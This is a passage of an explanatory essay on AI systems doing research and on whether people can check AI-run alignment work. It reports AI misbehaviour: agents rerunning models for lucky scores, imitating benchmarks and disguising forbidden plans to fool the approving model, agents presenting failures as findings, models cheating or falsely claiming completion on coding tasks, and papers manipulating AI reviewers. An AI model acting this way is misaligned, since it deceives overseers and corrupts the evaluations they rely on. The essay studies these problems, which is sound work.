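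One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it above the workshop's usual threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised, because researchers had not yet agreed on how to publish work by AI.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while ICLR's main conference accepted 32%. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. The result therefore shows that the system can produce an ordinary workshop paper, which was new, but not that it usually does. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

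People also did some of the selecting. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier report on the same test, the system generated about 40 ideas and the team picked three. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the text or code. The team's stated aim was to get at least one paper through review, not to measure how often the system could do so.

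The reviewers also missed a serious problem, which the team found when it examined the code. About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, so a model could have scored well by memorizing examples. Neither of the two reviews that the team had permission to publish mentions the overlap. One reviewer wrote that the method acts on the network's hidden state (its running memory), when it actually acts on the input, an easy mistake given the paper's unclear wording. The other reported a confidence of 2, meaning that the reviewer had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

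Other developers have reported acceptances. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers that Carl, a system from the company Autoscience, produced with varying amounts of human input. Another company, Intology, had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

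Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one success 88% of the time. An acceptance is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many papers were rejected.

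### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, asked for papers with an AI system as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the event received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models scored each complete submission from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert who had not seen the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

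The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other, but some models scored much higher than others. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. On the 79 papers that people also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the human expert's by an average of 2.73 points and GPT-5's by 0.91. No person reviewed the other 174 papers, so it isn't known how many good ones the models rejected.

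Authors had to declare how much of the work AI had done. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. By these percentages, the conference accepted about 7 of the 59 papers done almost entirely by AI (12%) and 41 of the other 194 (21%), a gap that could be due to chance.

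The clearest finding concerns references, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. The organisers' program searched the web for every reference and flagged suspicious ones in all but 111 of the 253 papers. Some of these may be real but hard to find. Even so, many of the human co-authors evidently had not checked their reference lists.

### Ratings of AI-generated ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals from an AI agent with proposals from 49 experts in language technology, who wrote one each. The agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which were the AI's. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the experts'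 and slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to be sure of the difference in feasibility.

The reviewers agreed only a little more often than chance. Si and colleagues measured 56.1% agreement, compared with 50% expected by chance and 66.0% among NeurIPS 2021 reviewers. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalyzed 98 of the ideas and found that two reviewers gave the same novelty score, on a ten-point scale, 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Most of these ideas had only two ratings, so a single idea's average score is weak evidence about that idea.

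Disagreement of this kind doesn't invalidate the comparison between the two groups, because noise largely cancels when researchers average the scores of 49 ideas. Two other objections are more serious. First, the test compared the best of thousands of machine ideas with a single idea from each person, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes. That fairly tests what the system can deliver, but it doesn't show that a typical AI idea is as good as a typical expert's. Second, the selection was less powerful than it sounds. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct, and the program that ranked them agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time.

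The second objection is that reviewers may share a preference for proposals that merely sound new. A follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested this by having 43 of the ideas carried out as full projects and scoring the results.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, as proposals | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
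| AI ideas, as proposals | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Human ideas, after the project | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, after the project | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

AI ideas led on every measure as proposals but trailed on all of them once the projects were finished. The final gaps are small, 0.2 to 0.7 points, and with about 20 projects in each group they could be due to chance. The drop in the AI ideas' scores is much clearer, at 1.0 to 2.0 points. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and as a group they were too optimistic about the AI's ideas.

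Raters sometimes agree much more. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experts compared AI proposals with reference proposals and chose the same proposal as likelier to have impact in 12 of 15 cases, a kappa of 0.625. But with only 15 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The proposals also came from models of very different strength, which makes it easier to agree on the better one.

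### Improving a score

AI systems do best at research when a program can score their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in small language models. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each agent described its proposed training method in writing before seeing any result. Another model checked the code against the rules, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.

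Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and failing any one of them gave zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best method for each behavior closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success). For all ten behaviors, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

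The agents' best method beat the best human one on the seven behaviors for which 28 researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers had no more than eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents made about 150 attempts on most behaviors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the best of so many noisy scores is "biased upwards".

Monitoring after the runs found that agents had cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score by chance, and one of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard. In ten cases the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan so that the model that approved methods would not recognize it. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. The true number could be higher,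 because the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables was built to handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper and computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version on the NeurIPS form.

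| | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both overall scores amount to rejection. The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves, including literature searches, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments, but they made poor research choices. They began with promising ideas much like the original authors', dismissed them after small tests, often on data they had made up, and then presented the failure as a finding. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

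The agents also had AI reviews of their drafts. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents needed a new approach, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter program could distinguish bad research from good or would have rejected any paper, because they had no good agent-written paper to test it on.

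Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the question in their own way. A single reviewer's score is also usually a weak guide to a paper's quality. But some of the faults don't depend on taste. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review, and the personas paper had no figures in its main text. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced nearly all the same failures.

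The two studies used the same model, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. In the Anthropic study, an agent learned within about an hour whether a method had worked. In the other study, the agents had to decide whether an experiment was a fair test of an idea and when to start again, without a score to show when they had chosen badly.

### Proofs without a ranking

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that a proof checker can read. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

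For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, the checker establishes whether the theorem follows, which no reviewer of a machine learning paper can do. It can't rank the theorems by importance, and someone who read one manuscript every working day would need almost three years to finish. Journals and mathematicians will therefore have to use their own judgment, which will differ, to choose what to read.

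### Picking the best of many candidates

A developer who can generate 100 papers cheaply needs a way to find the best one. The cost of using a noisy judge for this can be worked out. Suppose the papers' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus random error. If the judge's reliability is R, the correlation between score and quality is √R. The highest of N scores lies on average some number of standard deviations above the mean, which statisticians call the expected maximum, m(N). The expected quality of the winner is then

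√R × m(N)

For 100 papers, m(N) is about 2.5, so a perfect judge would pick a paper 2.5 standard deviations above average. One reviewer with a reliability of 0.3, roughly the level that the NeurIPS experiments imply, would pick one only about 1.4 standard deviations above average (0.55 × 2.5).

| Number of papers | Perfect judge | Three reviewers (R = 0.55) | One reviewer (R = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
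| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Generating more papers helps even when the judge is poor. On average, one unreliable reviewer choosing from 1,000 papers picks a better paper than a perfect judge choosing from ten. This holds only if the papers really differ, and they may not: only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas in Si and colleagues' study were distinct.

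The winner's score also greatly exaggerates its quality. With R = 0.3 and 100 papers, the winner scores on average 4.6 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, and 3.2 of those are luck. A second reviewer would score it only 1.4 above the mean on average. A developer should therefore test the winner again with something that played no part in choosing it. The Anthropic study used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one in simulated conversations. The agents' reruns counted as cheating because running the same model repeatedly and keeping the best score selects only for luck.

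### When authors can exploit a shared bias

The calculation so far assumes that whatever judges agree on is quality. Suppose every judge also likes something unrelated to quality, such as confident wording, that varies between papers with a standard deviation of σ. The winning paper's expected advantage from this bias is then σ² times its expected advantage from quality. The table assumes 100 papers and the same random error for each judge as before.

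| Spread of the shared bias (σ) | Correlation between two judges | Winner's quality, one judge | Winner's quality, unlimited judges | Share of the winner's advantage due to bias, unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 90% |

As the bias grows, the judges agree more and choose worse papers. Extra judges add almost nothing in the last row.

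Human authors have long had some idea of what reviewers like, but each attempt to use that knowledge took months. An AI author can write 100 versions of the same paper and keep the one that a reviewing program scores highest. The research is identical in every version, so any lasting gain in the score comes from bias. If differences in wording make the scores vary by half a standard deviation of true quality, the highest-scoring of 100 versions will score about 1.25 standard deviations above the average version. That would lift an average paper above almost 90% of its competitors if none of them did the same.

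*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records. It cites controlled studies in which authors could raise a reviewer's scores without improving the evidence, and could use repeated feedback from a reviewing program to tune a manuscript. Wang, Li and colleagues warn that a fixed test of an AI reviewer may overstate how reliable it will be once authors can query it. They found that direct evidence of how authors adapt after conferences introduce safeguards is much scarcer. At Agents4Science, the organisers caught two papers containing attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers and accepted neither.

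Developers face the same problem when they use AI reviewers to measure their own progress. Yamada and colleagues report that a reviewing program they built scores the AI Scientist's papers higher with each generation of model. That program also accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected in 2025. The rising scores may mean that newer models do better research, or only that they write in a way the program scores highly.

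Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make similar claims in *ScientistTwo* for a system from Google Cloud. Two AI reviewers gave its papers higher average ratings than accepted papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. One was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had approved early drafts of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' experts later rejected. The system's other results are harder to inflate with good writing. It beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems, and the developers report that they reran the code to confirm each number and found no invented citations among 1,814 references.

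## The dispute over whether people can check AI-run research

In the Anthropic study, a program scored the agents' methods, and the agents did well. The agents had no such score on the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, and experts rejected both papers. Some AI developers still want AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe, with people judging the results. That plan depends on how well people can judge research they did not do.

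### The plan

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In March 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that researchers could build a "minimal viable product", an AI system good enough at alignment research to help with the rest, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. OpenAI took up the idea the next year. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever that had four years to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and use it to align systems far more capable than people.

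Leike has since moved to Anthropic, where parts of the plan are already routine. He reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude, the company's model, now writes almost all of the research code and does most of the transcript reading.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the plan matters because human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI systems speed up the work of making AI more capable while safety research still moves at human speed, safety research will fall behind.

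### Leike's claim that judging is easier than doing

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) lists five reasons to expect success, one of which is that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. If this also holds for alignment research, people will get much more done by judging AI systems' work than by doing the research themselves. Leike notes exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and poor nutritional supplements flood the market because buyers can't tell what is in them.

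Leike uses peer review as one of his examples. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet the two committees agreed on 77% of decisions, and on 94% for orals and spotlights. He calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate" and contrasts it with the 70% to 80% agreement among the people OpenAI paid to rate its models' answers.

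The 94% figure is no evidence for Leike's claim. If the two 2021 committees had picked the same number of orals and spotlights at random, they would still have agreed on about 94% of papers. Leike describes the figure as agreement on accepting such papers, but when one committee chose a paper for an oral or spotlight, the other rejected it about half the time.

The committees' 77% agreement is better than the 65% expected by chance, but comparing it directly with the agreement among OpenAI's raters is misleading. If those raters were choosing between two answers, they would have agreed half the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their 70% to 80% agreement would be a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.35 for the committees.

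A weaker version of the argument still holds. Reviewers spent about 1% as much time on the papers as the authors had, yet the committees agreed more often than chance would predict. Leike asks whether people would have counted chance-level agreement against his plan. They should have, so the actual result counts modestly in his favor. But it shows only that quick judgments are partly repeatable, not that they are correct, which the plan requires.

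Leike also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden behavior in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss it. He leaves open how much easier it is to evaluate work than to produce it without feedback from the real world. If a reviewer can't run a program because it might be malicious, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

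### The replies

The online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* contains most of the objections that people still make. The first is that training an AI system to produce proposals that reviewers like also rewards proposals that fool reviewers.

One commenter supposed that 2^200 of all possible texts of a certain length are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and that 2^100 of those are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, or about 1 in 10^30. Another commenter guessed that if a leading researcher studied each proposal for five years, only 2^150 would still look promising. About one in a quadrillion of those would be correct.

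The numbers are invented, and a defender of the plan pointed out that the same count applies to human authors, whose papers are not all persuasive nonsense. Nobody writes proposals by picking texts at random, so the count proves little by itself. The outcome depends on whether training steers a system towards correct proposals or merely persuasive ones. The previous section's calculation, with its 100 versions of one paper, shows how selection can reward persuasion alone.

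Leike conceded part of the objection. He doubts that people could reliably reject every bad proposal on their own, but he hopes that people helped by AI assistants that point out flaws will be better at judging proposals than AI systems are at producing convincing bad ones.

His supporters also argue that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal, human research is in trouble too, because whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else. An opponent replied that the greater danger is that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows. Designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken only a tenth of the effort that people had already put into learning what makes a cipher good, and nobody has proved it secure. Another commenter added that human proposals may contain honest mistakes,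 but nobody has selected them for looking sound when they aren't.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that he needs months or years to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good. Aaron Scher, an AI safety researcher, suspects that this confidence comes from the times people have read a terrible paper and correctly dismissed it. Someone directing research also has to know which of the other papers contain ideas worth building on.

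Scher gives examples of how long researchers can take to recognize flawed work. Psychologists spent years following up effects that later failed to replicate. By his rough recollection, alignment researchers took four to eight months to turn against CCS, a method for finding what a language model believes from its internal activity, even though many had read the paper. He also objects that evaluating research might be only slightly easier than doing it, which would not be enough for a plan that relies on people checking AI-run research.

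Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion that reviewers recognise poor papers better than good ones partly supports Scher, though restriction of range explains some of the difference. Scher also offers a counterargument to his own view. A company running many AI researchers in parallel could tolerate pursuing some bad ideas, because later work would expose them, as long as nothing critical to safety depended on them in the meantime.

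### Research that experiments can test

Carlsmith agrees that some alignment research is hard to evaluate, but he thinks much of it isn't. He sorts research by how people can check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Examples | Carlsmith's view of people's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | A fixed measurement | Predicting internet text more accurately, lowering a model's rate of cheating | Easiest to judge |
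| Empirical science | Experiments, predictions, sometimes proofs | Biology, physics, most experiments on AI models | Fairly strong |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, futurism, overall strategies for AI safety | Weak |

The theory of relativity belongs in the middle row because other scientists could test its predictions, even though producing it took a lot of abstract thought. Carlsmith expects AI systems to automate empirical alignment research about as easily as biology or physics. They could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual alignment research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a first trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

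One critic thought the line was less clear than this. He had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their signalling chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. He concluded that one of the experiments had instead measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Repeating both experiments would have confirmed both numbers, so somebody had to notice the hidden assumption that they measured the same thing. Carlsmith replied that once someone has suggested the explanation, further experiments can test it.

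The critic answered that people can check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Litvak's AI reviewers had the same weakness, since the errors that none of them caught were omissions.

Leike's current strategy, in Carlsmith's terms, is to turn as much alignment research as possible into work that raises a number. Leike admits that his team made little progress during 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which require judgment because they have no clear criteria for success. But researchers can measure, for example, how much of a strong model's ability they recover when they train it on a weaker model's labels, or how often one AI system succeeds in provoking bad behavior in another. Where judgment can't be avoided, Leike suggests generating many findings, filtering them and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

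### How sound-looking research could mislead

The most detailed case against the plan comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that even if the AIs doing the research are honest and don't sabotage it, they could still lead people to release a dangerous system that they believed was safe.

They start from what the research has to deliver, which is an overall safety assessment before each new AI system takes over more of the work. The assessment estimates the probability that the system is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. That probability has to be both low and calibrated, so that about 1% of systems given a 1% risk turn out to be schemers.

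Producing that estimate involves fuzzy tasks. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. Others are hard because people's judgment is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues put two central tasks in that group. Developers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. The first task is judging how well results from these substitutes apply to the powerful system. The second is combining many such results into one number.

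If human judgment on a task is systematically wrong, an AI system trained on that judgment will make mistakes that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect these mistakes to be harder to catch than the ones human researchers make.

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
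- Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.
- The systems may produce more research than people can carefully read.
- Solutions for very capable systems may use arguments that no person can follow.

Current models already make such errors, though many are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt finds that AI systems seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check.

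The estimate can be wrong even if every paper is right, because the papers may share an assumption. Suppose, for example, that developers initially think a new system has a 50% chance of scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a safe system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the system passes them all. If the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on a mistaken theory of how such systems behave, and that a scheming system would therefore pass them all. The probability is then about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

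One reader of the paper objected that people will know some AI-generated work is bad and will trust all of it less. Millions of AI papers might then change minds only as much as thousands of human ones, so the plan would waste effort more than it would mislead people. That is plausible, but in this example the discount has to apply to the whole body of research rather than to each test separately. If developers treated a pass as only 1.2 times as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one, they would still estimate a 14% probability of scheming after ten passes. A hundred passes would lower that estimate to almost zero, though the true probability would still be about 9%.

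Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, made a similar argument in a comment on Leike's 2026 post. He thinks human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that this won't happen if one model or a few related ones do all the research. He added that every stage of a project involves small judgment calls, so people can't single them out for checking. Leike agreed that shared errors are a worry, but he expects that people will oversee the important results for some time and can steer the models around such errors. He also expects that most of the small judgment calls won't matter much.

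### What peer review can say about this

Of these writers, only Leike brings in peer review. Carlsmith relies on the progress of the empirical sciences, Scher on fields that followed bad results for years, and Bowkis and colleagues on the history of physics and psychology. Using the NeurIPS experiments to support the doubters requires a further inference.

The best support for doubting that people can check AI-run research is that experts disagree even when they have plenty of time and no reason to deceive. Co-authors at NeurIPS often disagreed about which of their joint papers was better, and when two committees reviewed the same paper, few members changed their minds after seeing the other committee's reasons. Alignment researchers disagree too. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano,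 another alignment researcher, although both were honest.

The NeurIPS experiments mostly measure whether reviewers agree on which papers to accept, while a developer reading a safety result mainly needs to know whether it is true. NeurIPS committees accept only about a quarter of submissions, and many disputes are about whether a competent paper is interesting enough. Fatal flaws settled very few of the disputed decisions in 2021. Tests with planted errors are more relevant, and human reviewers missed most of those errors, but they were volunteers with other work to do. None of these experiments shows how well ten specialists would do if a company assigned them to check one crucial result for a month.

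Bowkis and colleagues are also more concerned about errors that all the judges share than about disagreement between judges, and their argument would be just as strong if the two NeurIPS committees had agreed on every paper.

Another objection is that science has never depended on reviewers alone. Other researchers repeat an experiment or try to use its result, which tends to expose false claims. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory persuaded physicists to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this process has usually worked, though better in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology.

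They reply that alignment research may not have time to correct its mistakes. In most fields people find out that an idea is wrong by using it, but acting on a wrong safety assessment means releasing the system. Even the correction that Scher describes looks too slow. By Leike's dates, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 four months later and Opus 4.5 eight weeks after that. A flawed method that took four to eight months to reject could have helped to approve at least one new model in the meantime.

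Model releases have given useful feedback so far. Leike says that several models from early 2025 cheated on tests or deceived people, and that fairly simple changes to training have since made Anthropic's models much better behaved. He calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch. The two sides differ mainly about what happens later. Leike thinks that overseers will still be able to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, since alignment is their own field, and that this AI can then work out how to handle more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues think that unnoticed errors could build up along the way, and that the first clear sign of one might be a catastrophe.

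### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to split a hard judgment into parts that people can check. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim until the dispute comes down to one point that a person can judge. Many of the parts will still be fuzzy, though, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. Kim and colleagues' graders had about the same kappa on whether a criticism was correct as on whether it was significant, so the narrower question did not bring them closer to agreement. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods can't combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on each other.

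Researchers can test judges by planting flaws in the work they review. In 2022, Leike proposed deliberately making an AI system's work better or worse and measuring how often people notice, with and without AI help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a whole collection of papers while another team tries to find them. These tests measure only how well people find flaws that somebody thought to plant. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers overlook, so the tests will probably overestimate how well judges catch real errors.

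Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing evaluation methods on questions with known answers. Non-experts could judge work that experts can easily assess, or AI systems could tackle problems that researchers solved after the systems' training data ended. Both tests are practical now, but neither covers questions that nobody has been able to settle, including much of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research.

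To deal with shared assumptions, developers could borrow a technique from safety engineering and map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. In the example with ten papers, a map would show the theory that all ten relied on. Someone would still have to estimate the chance that the theory is wrong, and the probability of scheming depends almost entirely on that estimate. It is about 9% if the estimate is 10%, and about 1% if the estimate is 1%. The map would also miss any connections that nobody has noticed.

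Carlsmith also wants developers to slow down in building more capable systems, because extra time would let research errors come to light before anyone acts on them. He doubts that companies and governments could slow down for long. The extra time would help most with claims that experiments can test, and much less with disagreements like the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano, which ten years of argument had not resolved.
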